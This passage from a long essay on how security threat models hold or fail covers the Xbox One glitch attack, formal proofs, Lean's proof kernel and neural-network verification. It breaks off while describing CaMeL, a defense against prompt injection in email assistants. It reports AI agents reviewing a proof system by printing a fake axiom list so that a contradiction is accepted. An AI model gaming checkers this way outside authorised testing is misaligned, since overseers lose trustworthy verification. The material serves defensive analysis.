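An attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. The restricted regions made the attack roughly a hundred times harder to complete. That would have been a strong defense if each attempt had cost money, but an attacker can leave a cheap circuit restarting the console until an attempt works. This took between one and 30 minutes in Gaasedelen's tests. Finding the right timings beforehand took millions of restarts and wore out several flash chips.

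The attack succeeds before the boot ROM has checked the next program's signature. The attacker can then decrypt and change every later layer, including the hypervisor. Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update because the boot ROM is part of the silicon, and any update would load only after the attacker had taken control.

### Later models

The attack worked only on the original 2013 design. Gaasedelen said the Xbox One S, the Xbox One X and the newer Series consoles were not affected, according to KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked*. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had turned on monitors that detect sudden voltage drops, according to The CyberSec Guru. Microsoft's David Weston publicly mentioned glitch protection in the Xbox One X in *Hardening With Hardware* (2018). Later chips also split start-up and security between two processors.

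Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the monitors too, because the chip has to run some logic to decide whether to use them. But by early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported breaking a later model. In October, *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) described a new hack of Sony's PlayStation 5 that let owners pirate games, but it still discussed Xbox jailbreaks as something for the future.

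### Whether the threat model failed

Bliss broke Microsoft's threat model for the 2013 console rather than bypassing it, because the model covered this attack. Microsoft had assumed that the main chip was trustworthy, and Gaasedelen made it misbehave. But Microsoft had also assumed that attackers could reach every pin, including the ones that supply power, and it had built defenses against glitches into the boot ROM.

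The cost limit probably failed as well. To repeat the attack, an owner needs a hobbyist's microcontroller, a transistor, a few wires and the skill to remove some small parts from the circuit board. The materials cost far less than $600. Gaasedelen's two years of work would cost far more, but other attackers don't have to repeat the research.

Anyone repeating the attack still has a lot to do. In *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, a hobbyist called Torus describes trying to reproduce it from the recording of the talk. After about two months, in May 2026, Torus had managed only a preliminary glitch that turns the status codes back on. The attack is probably easier than this suggests, because Torus used unsuitable transistors and sometimes avoided looking at other people's solutions. Somebody may eventually sell a chip that automates the attack, but each buyer would still have to open the console and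 solder the chip in. Microsoft could also treat 2013 consoles with more suspicion online, since it can tell which model is connecting.

Microsoft's commercial goal was to protect the Xbox One while it was on sale, and it met that goal. It stopped making the console in 2020, more than five years before the attack, so the attack came too late to hurt sales. The public record supports the limited claim that nobody took full control of the console while it was on sale. RSA's users also aim for security over a limited period when they choose a key size.

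Some parts of the design held up better than others. Because of encryption and signatures, Microsoft didn't have to predict what an owner might connect in place of the hard drive or memory, and nobody has reported defeating either protection directly. Microsoft had no comparable way to limit what a glitched processor might do. It removed the aids that hackers had used on the Xbox 360 and tried to contain the damage from any fault, which made a glitch attack much harder but couldn't rule one out.

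### Whether enough people tried

Low interest among skilled attackers could also explain why the console went unhacked for so long. Since 2016, Microsoft has let owners switch an ordinary Xbox One into Developer Mode, which runs homemade software such as emulators for older consoles. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* reports the argument that this removed most people's reason to hack the console. Many of its games were also available on PC, often in better versions, and the PlayStation 4 outsold it by two to one.

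Developer Mode may have mattered more than its number of users suggests. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* criticizes the first Xbox for using one lock to keep out Linux, homemade software and copied games. That gave three groups a reason to break the same lock, and pirates could use the work of programmers who had no interest in piracy. Developer Mode gave many of those programmers what they wanted. Motive also seems to have mattered with the PlayStation 5. Barr writes that efforts to hack it took off after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028.

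Still, low interest can't explain the whole record. Developer Mode arrived more than two years after the console, so it couldn't have discouraged attackers before then. It also offers little to pirates, because owners can't play retail games while using it, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. A commenter on Hacker News says that the people who had hacked the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and were "just outgunned". The claim is anonymous, but Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* says Gaasedelen also noted that researchers had tried for years without success.

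The PlayStation 4, released the same month, is a rough comparison. Kotaku dates its jailbreak to 2016, although Chen's abstract still described it as uncracked three years later. The PlayStation 4 had more owners and no equivalent of Developer Mode, so the comparison can't show whether the Xbox One lasted longer because its security was better or because attackers had less reason to break it.

The attack is evidence for both explanations. It took two precisely timed faults and millions of restarts, far more than a casual owner would attempt, so the defenses were clearly strong. But a newcomer to glitching managed it in about two years, using equipment that was mostly available when the console was new. If several experienced teams had spent that long on the 2013 model, one of them would probably have broken it sooner. However, earlier attackers didn't have the AI tools that Gaasedelen used,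 and nobody has measured how much time those tools saved.

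## What the cases that held have in common

Microsoft kept the Xbox One's design secret, and nobody publicly took full control of the console for twelve years. SIKE's designers published theirs, and it lasted eleven. Openness alone clearly doesn't decide which threat models hold. Seven properties are worth testing as explanations:

- Attackers can send the system only a few simple kinds of input.
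- The goal is precise enough for people to agree on what counts as a failure.
- The security claim covers every attacker within the bound, whatever technique they use.
- The system is small and doesn't change.
- Outsiders can study the design.
- There is a security margin.
- The environment keeps to the designers' assumptions.

| Case | Narrow interface | Precise goal | Covers every attacker in the bound | Small and fixed | Open | Margin | Assumptions kept | Result |
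|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pad pages used once | yes | yes | proved | yes | no | no | yes | held |
| Soviet pad pages used twice | yes | yes | proved | yes | no | no | no | bypassed |
| AES-128 under one random key | yes | yes | claimed | yes | yes | yes | yes | held, less a factor of 3.7 |
| AES with lookup tables on a shared computer | yes | yes | claimed | yes | yes | yes | no | bypassed |
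| RSA with keys of the recommended size | yes | yes | claimed | yes | yes | yes | yes | held |
| SIKE | yes | yes | claimed | yes | yes | no | yes | broken |
| HAWK | yes | yes | claimed | yes | yes | no | yes | broken |
| seL4's isolation in the drone tests | yes | yes | proved | yes | yes | no | yes | held |
| seL4's confidentiality on ordinary chips | yes | yes | proved | yes | yes | no | no | bypassed |
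| WPA2 | no | partly | proved in parts | no | yes | no | no | proofs bypassed, WPA2 broken |
| Data diode | yes | yes | argued from physics | yes | partly | no | yes | held, few public tests |
| Bank modules | yes | partly | no | partly | partly | no | yes | broken |
| qmail | yes | yes | claimed | yes | yes | no | an unstated one failed | broken |
| Xbox One (2013) | no | yes | partly | partly | no | partly | no | broken after 12 years |

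Many of these scores are judgment calls. For example, the bank modules score only "partly" on having a precise goal, because their designers wanted to hide PINs but never said how much a single answer could reveal.

### Properties that some survivors lacked

Moscow published nothing about its one-time pads, yet the pages it used only once held against some of the best codebreakers. HAWK, SIKE and Rainbow all broke after years of public review. So openness is neither necessary nor enough for a system to hold. Its main benefit is that outsiders can find out how well a system withstands attack, sometimes before anyone depends on it.

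A margin matters most when nobody has a proof and attacks improve gradually, as with AES and RSA. A margin wouldn't have helped SIKE, since larger keys didn't stop the attack. But a margin can be useful even alongside a proof. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes how Hugo Krawczyk sped up a key agreement method by dropping a check on the other party's public key, which the security proof didn't seem to need. Earlier designers had added that check to stop a known attack. The proof had flaws, and the old attack worked on some versions of the new method.

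A narrow interface also isn't enough, since an attacker could find a PIN using little more than the bank module's command for checking one. It may not be necessary either. CompCert accepts any C program, about as wide an interface as software can have. Its verified middle stages still held up, though only against Csmith's random programs.

### One server, built in two ways

The number of commands a system accepts is a poor guide to its safety. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* explains why. The programmer means to build a machine with certain states, where each input moves it from one state to another. The real program only imitates that machine. A bug or a hardware fault can put the program into a state that the intended machine doesn't have, and the program will keep processing input from there. Whoever chooses the input is then programming a computer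 that nobody meant to build. Dullien calls this computer a weird machine, and an exploit is a program that runs on it.

Dullien's example is a toy server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, with a password and a secret in each pair. When someone sends a password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The attacker may pause the server at any moment and flip any one bit of its memory outside a few protected cells.

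One version of the server keeps its entries in a linked list, which saves time. Each entry takes up three memory cells, and the third cell gives the address of another entry. Suppose the attacker's entry sits next to the victim's:

| Cell | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | attacker's password | attacker's secret | address | victim's password | victim's secret | address |

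1. Another entry contains the address 6, which is 110 in binary. The attacker flips the last bit, making it 7.
2. The server now reads cells 7, 8 and 9 as one entry, so it treats the attacker's secret as a password.
3. The attacker sends that number. The server returns the contents of cell 8 and adds the three cells to its list of free space. To do this, it writes the address of the next free cell, 12, into cell 9, on top of the victim's password.
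4. The attacker sends 12 as a password and gets the victim's secret.

The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning each time. It stores no addresses, so a flipped bit can only alter a password or a secret. Dullien sorts the possible effects into five cases and proves that an attacker who couldn't flip bits could do just as well by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. With about 4.3 billion possible passwords, those messages raise the chance of getting the secret by at most about 2 in a million. The proof assumes that this version is secure when nobody tampers with its memory and that the attacker flips only one bit.

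Both versions are tiny and have the same interface and goal, but they differ in what an attacker can do after a single fault. A small system can be proved unexploitable if somebody can check everything a fault might lead to and show that none of it helps the attacker. Larger systems usually have far too many possibilities to check.

Dullien also explains why lists of attacks go out of date. Blocking one exploitation technique is like banning one idiom in a programming language. Attackers find another way to write the same program, and can then reuse that technique. Software makers have worked for years to stop attackers from redirecting a program to instructions of their choice. That wouldn't protect the linked-list server, which runs only its own instructions, in an order its programmer allowed.

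This account fits qmail's memory overflow and the Xbox One, where Gaasedelen caused two faults instead of one. It fits the bank modules less well, because they never entered an unintended state. Every command did what its designers meant it to do, and that intended behavior was enough to reveal the PINs. The laptops in the KRACK attack were also following the Wi-Fi standard. Dullien's method can show that a program is as safe as its design, but somebody still has to check the design.

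### Properties that every survivor had

Besides a narrow interface, the five cases that held share a precise goal, a claim that covers every attacker within the bound, a small system, and an environment that matched the assumptions.

Small size matters because people have to analyze the whole system. Klein, Murray and colleagues judged in *Provable Security* that machine-checked security proofs would remain too hard for large mainstream operating systems, and nobody has produced one for a system the size of Linux. But small size didn't prevent successful attacks on qmail or the Xbox One's 19-kilobyte boot ROM.

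It is less clear that systems benefit from staying the same. RSA held because its users kept moving to larger keys, and Microsoft couldn't repair the Xbox One because its boot ROM was permanent. qmail's code stayed the same while the computers running it changed.

A claim about every attacker is easy to make, and the designers of SIKE and HAWK made one too. Such a claim can hold up without a general proof, since neither AES nor RSA has one. Microsoft made no such claim about voltage glitches. It only listed obstacles to them, and those obstacles held until well after the console went off sale. A list of obstacles may be enough when the defenders need only a few years of protection.

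The cases that held have precise goals partly by definition, because nobody can say that a threat model held without knowing what it was supposed to guarantee. A precise goal can still miss something. The standard 1984 definition of a secure signature requires that nobody can forge another person's signature. Koblitz and Menezes point out that it doesn't stop Bob from making a new key under which Alice's existing signature passes as his own. If an online lottery used signed tickets, Bob could claim Alice's prize. In 2015 someone noticed that the same trick worked on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have obtained a certificate for any site, but the developers fixed the protocol before using it.

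The table's best evidence is for the last property. The Soviet pads, AES and seL4 each appear twice, with the same scores except for whether the assumptions were true, and each time the result changes from held to bypassed. That link is partly true by definition, but a false assumption doesn't always lead to an attack, at least not quickly. For example, processors were running instructions speculatively long before researchers disclosed Spectre.

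Users also have to be able to meet the assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) note that seL4's confidentiality theorem requires users to turn off device interrupts. Someone who needs interrupts and cares only about keeping memory separate gets no assurance from that theorem, even though a weaker version would probably be true.

Lasting security seems to require a precise goal, a claim about every attacker, a system small enough to analyze and an environment that behaves as assumed. Even together these aren't enough, because SIKE, HAWK and the bank modules failed even though their assumptions held. A narrow interface helps mainly by making the analysis possible.

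### How much fourteen rows can show

Herley would object to the word "necessary". Refuting the claim that a property is necessary for security would require an example of a secure system without it, but no observation can show that a system is secure. So the list of requirements only grows, because no evidence can show that one is unnecessary.

Herley's example is the rule that people should use a different password for every account. Following it is sufficient to stop a breach at one website from exposing accounts at others. If it is also necessary, a person with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords has to memorize 4,525 bits, equivalent to 1,362 digits of π. The passwords make up 4,000 of those bits, and remembering which password goes with which account takes about 525.

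Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three things that "secure" can mean. A system might withstand the attacks that people actually carry out over a fixed period, every possible attack, or every attack by someone with specified powers. Designers who set a capability bound claim the third, but the public often thinks they mean the second. In the table, "held" means only the first, a more modest claim that people can check by observation. The single-use Soviet pages are therefore enough to refute the claim that no threat model lasts ten years against skilled attackers without openness.

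The table is still weak evidence. Seven yes-or-no properties can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only fourteen rows, and several describe the same system. Anyone who fills it in already knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to find a missing property in every failure. The cases are also famous, and famous survivors are a biased sample. Here, "looks necessary" means that this small set contains no counterexample.

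### When the proof is right and the model is wrong

Since 2004 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have argued that security proofs often mislead the people who rely on them. One of their examples is Bluetooth. Two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, and each point has an x and a y coordinate. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and their owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the method secure. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker between the devices could replace both y coordinates with zero. The displayed numbers still matched, because the devices calculated them from the x coordinates and some random values. One time in four, both devices ended up with a key of zero. Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object, so in the proof any change to a point changed the number.

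The same thing happened twice to TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption with a check for tampering was secure, but the proof left out padding, the filler that completes the last block of a message. Two years later researchers recovered parts of messages by sending altered versions and working out whether the recipient had rejected them for bad padding or for failing the tampering check. The designers then made the two rejections take nearly the same time. A 2011 proof assumed that attackers couldn't tell them apart at all, but in 2013 researchers exploited the tiny timing difference that remained. The 2018 version of TLS dropped that type of encryption.

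In the 1990s the cryptographer Victor Shoup wrote that such proofs rule out all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined." Koblitz and Menezes reply that Shoup has repeatedly turned out to be wrong. This is a little unfair for Bluetooth and TLS, because the attackers bypassed those proofs by using details that the models left out. Shoup's statement is still true within the models.

But some of their other examples are schemes that researchers broke. The designers of one encryption scheme based its proof on a new mathematical problem and claimed that an attack would take at least 2^80 steps. Other researchers solved the problem and recovered private keys in 5 minutes for one version and 30 minutes for another.

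A security proof can also be correct and guarantee almost nothing. It typically shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some hard problem with some extra work. Koblitz and Menezes cite an analysis of a central theorem in lattice cryptography that found the extra work is a factor of 2^504 for reasonable key sizes. Even if the hard problem took 2^504 steps to solve, the theorem wouldn't rule out a one-step attack on the scheme.

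### Replies from the defenders of proof

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, answered their first article in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He argues that because attackers act after the design is finished and look for whatever the designer didn't expect, designers can justify assumptions only about attackers' computing ability, never about their strategy. Intuition is least reliable in this situation, so rigorous definitions and proofs matter more in cryptography than in other sciences. When a proved scheme fails, Goldreich blames the definition. Some texts, for example, defined encryption as secure if nobody could work out the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition.

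Goldreich is right that defenders shouldn't make assumptions about the attacker's strategy, but limiting only the attacker's computing power isn't enough. The timing attacks on AES and TLS needed little computation, only a way to measure time, so a threat model also has to limit what attackers can observe and access. Goldreich could reply that those definitions were inadequate too, but if we blame the definition every time, no failure can ever count against the method.

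Koblitz and Menezes think it is hopeless to capture side channels in a formal model. Existing attempts assume, for example, that at most half of a key leaks, and nobody can guarantee that. The time protection planned for seL4 is more promising, because it is meant to leave nothing for the attacker to measure.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole categories of attack and let testers concentrate on the rest. They agree with the cryptographer Jonathan Katz that rejecting proofs in cryptography for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". They mostly want designers to stop using the phrase "provable security".

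People who verify software give a similar defense. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, said in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", leaving attackers and reviewers with its assumptions. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot likewise value a formal guarantee for concentrating the remaining doubt on its assumptions.

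Murray and van Oorschot describe one case where this worked well for seL4. When the team finished its confidentiality proof in November 2012, it warned that the proof might miss information left in parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when switching between programs, so one program could have used it to signal to another. The team then used further proofs to search a detailed model of the processor for similar leaks.

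Few users study assumptions that closely. Benjamin Pierce, an expert on formal methods, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. In February 2018 Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". Martin Dehnel-Wild told the 2026 seL4 Summit that the field's obstacles were largely self-inflicted and that a history of over-promising was one of them.

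Böhme suggests that developers treat each successful attack as a counterexample and fix both the system and the method that missed the flaw. Researchers did this for WPA2 when they built a model detailed enough to include KRACK. But the process can be slow. For TLS, it took 17 years from the first proof and ended with the designers replacing the part they had been repairing.

### How much the defenders had to foresee

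The defenses that held did not rely on predicting each attack. Within their bounds, Shannon's theorem, seL4's proof and the missing light detector in a data diode all work whatever technique the attacker uses. AES and RSA also relied on a forecast, because their security margins had to be large enough to cover attacks that nobody could name in advance.

Microsoft did rely on a list of obstacles against voltage glitches, and that is where Gaasedelen got in.

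Defenders who rely on a capability bound still need foresight, but they have to anticipate how their assumptions could fail instead of how attackers will think. The KGB did not foresee duplicate pages in its one-time pads, AES programmers did not foresee attackers timing the encryption, and Bernstein did not foresee mail servers with more memory. All three oversights concerned ordinary facts about factories and computers.

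Assumptions are easier to list than attacks, though a single assumption can cover many possible failures. Assuming that "the hardware works correctly" excludes Rowhammer, voltage glitches and every fault that nobody has discovered yet. But defenders can often check an assumption themselves. Soviet officials could have found the duplicate pages by inspecting their own printing plant, but they had no similar way to learn what methods the codebreakers at Arlington Hall would think of.

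## AI systems whose output must pass a small checker

In some deployments, a large AI model's output has no effect until a small, ordinary program accepts it. The program applies the same rules whether the output is correct, mistaken or designed to fool it. This removes the need to list everything the model might produce, which would be impossible. Computer-checked mathematics works this way. Small neural networks with proved limits and email assistants that act only through fixed rules come fairly close.

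### How Lean accepts a proof

Lean, the language in which AI agents wrote the lean-zip compression library, separates finding a proof from checking it. A person or an AI model may find the proof by any method. The result is a record of every logical step, and a small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of rules. Here is a very short proof:

```
theorem demo (P Q : Prop) (rule : P → Q) (fact : P) : Q := rule fact
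```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true. The proof is `rule fact`, which applies the implication to the known fact. The kernel checks that `fact` is the proof of P that `rule` needs, then accepts the result as a proof of Q. If the author had written `rule rule`, the kernel would have rejected it, because `rule` proves that P implies Q, not that P is true. Long proofs consist of an enormous number of steps about as simple as this one.

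Lean's threat model bounds the attacker's capabilities. The attacker may submit any proof, and Lean's developers don't have to guess who wrote it or why. They do have to trust the kernel, which checks the proof, and somebody has to check that the theorem statement means what people think it means.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, so someone reading a line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that it was correct. They had checked four things:

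1. *The statement is right.* Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used nothing of Alpöge's, and two tools confirmed that the theorems matched.
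4. *The proof is valid.* Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines to state, is that any complex number where the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2. The statement excludes the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function has no true value.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes an exported proof that takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One checker, con-leche, checked its 1.47 million definitions and theorems in three minutes and 15 seconds on a large server. Another, nanoda, took 28 minutes. Older versions of two checkers declined to give a verdict because they didn't support one construction in the proof, which is how a security checker should handle input it doesn't support.

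The export also matters for security because compiling a Lean project can run its author's code, which might tamper with the check. The export contains only data, so the checkers never run that code.

Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) offers a 265-page guide for human readers, written with three AI models. On 22 November, the guide still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the theorem was true before they had a complete, readable account of why.

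### The wrong statement, or an extra axiom

Few theorems have a statement that experts vetted in advance. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This statement is false because zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

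Lean would reject any proof of that version. A statement that is true but weaker than people think is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

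Some theorem statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. One blogger reported not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its Lean version. They also prove that no algorithm can always resolve the ambiguities in written mathematics. Neither result undermines a Lean proof whose statement is right, since that proof doesn't depend on the written one. But they do mean that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper it comes with is correct.

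An author can also cheat by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A false axiom can be used to prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and for the Riemann hypothesis it lists only the three standard ones. But the list has to come from a source the author can't alter. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a system that read the list from the build log. A Lean file can print anything to that log, so AI agents reviewing the system printed a clean list and got a proof of a contradiction accepted. The system now uses a separate program to work out the axioms.

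Some shortcuts widen the trusted computing base without looking suspicious. Lean's `native_decide` command proves a statement by compiling and running a program and accepting the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this adds Lean's entire compiler to what people must trust, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions.

### Bugs in the checkers

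On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in arithmetic. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited two unrelated mistakes. Before checking certain complicated definitions, the kernel rewrites them in a simpler form. In rare cases part of the definition vanished during the rewriting, so the kernel never looked at it. nanoda did look at that part, but a version from a week earlier had a different bug. The disproof, which Kumar had made with AI help, had in that spot the kind of faulty expression that the old nanoda let through. It could also get past Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from possibly dishonest authors, according to Lean (2026). This broke Lean's threat model, which is supposed to cover any proof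 that anyone submits. The developers had a fix an hour after the bug report.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thought the episode exposed a design flaw. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that Lean's kernel does too much and says that no independent checker was known to have caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported some contrary evidence. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI model specialized in security to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, but an attacker who can study both may find a bug in each.

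The stronger remedy is to prove a checker correct. Claude, supervised by Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is a little circular, since a bug in the kernel could hide a fault in con-leche. The compiler that builds con-leche could also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a translation into Rust that guards against this, because the two compilers are unlikely to share a mistake.

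That precaution was useful in November. The Riemann proof was built for Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the flaw that Trail of Bits used to make a false proof look checked. The flaw was in text-handling code outside the kernel. The proof's acceptance doesn't depend on that version, because nanoda is written in Rust and con-leche was compiled with a later version of Lean.

Strong AI models caused the sudden run of bug reports and also made the repair fast. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. That is reassuring about current models, but the design doesn't depend on models behaving this way.

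### AI-written code with a proof

The same proof kernel can check proofs about programs, and AI has greatly reduced the labor of writing them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. The work took the two researchers 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. The seL4 team had spent 11 person-years on a kernel of roughly the same size. The xv6 proof also covers the boot code, the assembly code and several processor cores running at once, none of which seL4's main proofs cover. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6.

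According to one of the theorems, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds whatever order the cores act in and whenever the power fails. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will ever print anything, and nobody has proved that one program can't spy on another. The proof also assumes that the chip matches its formal description. Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines, but the researchers had to design the layers of the proof, and their instructions to Claude were about three times as long as their paper.

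Models do less well when they must write both the program and the proof with less help. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave ordinary language models thousands of specifications. The models produced verified programs for 27 percent of those in Lean and 82 percent of those in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proving. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, set a harder test of 43 projects, each spanning several files. The best agent fully solved 27 of them. While the test was being built, agents could also prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

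A program can also be "verified" against an empty specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming tasks using an earlier team's method, which translates each program into Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on one set of tasks. Of those, 94.7 percent specified nothing about their results, so Dafny had checked only things like whether the program would finish. Only 1.9 percent had a requirement on the result that was tied to a definition in the specification. The method did not prompt Claude to write such requirements, so the fault lies in reporting the 99.1 percent alone.

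Requiring a promise doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 passes. In their own system, which ties every promise to the specification, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

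Proofs can also let a machine accept untrusted code. Linux allows users to load small programs into its kernel after a built-in check. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for proofs that come with such programs, so that Linux could accept some that the built-in check can't verify. The checker's developers used AI to write the proof that it is sound. They also proved limits on the time and memory it uses, a kind of protection that qmail left to the administrator.

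Even a small checker needs more than its builders' own tests. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) recounts six independent reviews of the formal rules behind an AI-built checker. Four found serious faults, although the project's own tests had all passed each time. In one case, two parts of the system read a specially crafted name differently, and a false claim passed both.

### Small networks that steer aircraft

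In mathematics and programming, the model can be any size because only its output has to pass the checker. Another approach is to prove something about the neural network itself. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too big for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers describing the other aircraft's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

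Each network has 300 internal neurons and 13,305 adjustable numbers. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A toy network shows how a proof can cover every input. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, one neuron computes x, another computes 2x − 1 (or zero if that is negative), and the network outputs the first minus the second. The claim to prove is that the output never exceeds 0.6.

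Looking at each neuron separately isn't enough, because the first can reach 1 and the second can be 0, which only shows that the output is at most 1. So the verifier splits the problem:

- If x is at most 0.5, the second neuron gives zero, and the output is x, which is at most 0.5.
- If x is more than 0.5, the output is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is less than 0.5.

Two cases per neuron cover infinitely many inputs, but 300 neurons could produce 2^300 combinations of cases, about 2 × 10^90, so practical tools try to rule out large numbers of them at once.

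In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One is that "clear of conflict" is never the network's preferred advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying toward the drone, with both moving at more than 950 feet a second. They proved this for 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out three meant for aircraft well separated in height.

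The property is exact and leaves nothing to chance, but it is weak, because at those speeds the aircraft are less than a second apart. The proof doesn't show that the network warned the drone earlier, or that it recommends turning the right way. People have to choose the properties and make sure that the sensors are accurate and that the aircraft can carry out the turn. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that some verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, and they found images that such a verifier had certified as safe but that the network misclassified when run on a real computer, which rounds its results.

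Verification tools have improved since then, and an annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them. In 2026, the organizers ran all the tools on standard hardware (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2025, entrants had to finalize their tools' settings before they saw the final tests (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The largest network in the 2022 and 2023 editions was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

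That figure somewhat overstates what the tools can do. For image classifiers, they usually check whether one particular picture keeps its label when someone slightly changes its pixels, and a positive result doesn't cover any other picture. Large language models are thousands of times bigger still, but size may not be the main obstacle. Nobody has written down a property of a chatbot's replies that is as exact as the one about the approaching aircraft and also covers what people care about.

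### CaMeL and the meeting notes

When an email assistant built on a language model reads a message from a stranger, the message may contain instructions meant for the assistant. This is called prompt injection. In March 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The paper describes CaMeL, a defense that limits what such instructions can affect instead of trying to make the model recognize them.

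Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. His address is in the meeting notes." CaMeL uses two models. The planner sees the user's request but none of the files or emails, and writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
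document = find_file(name)
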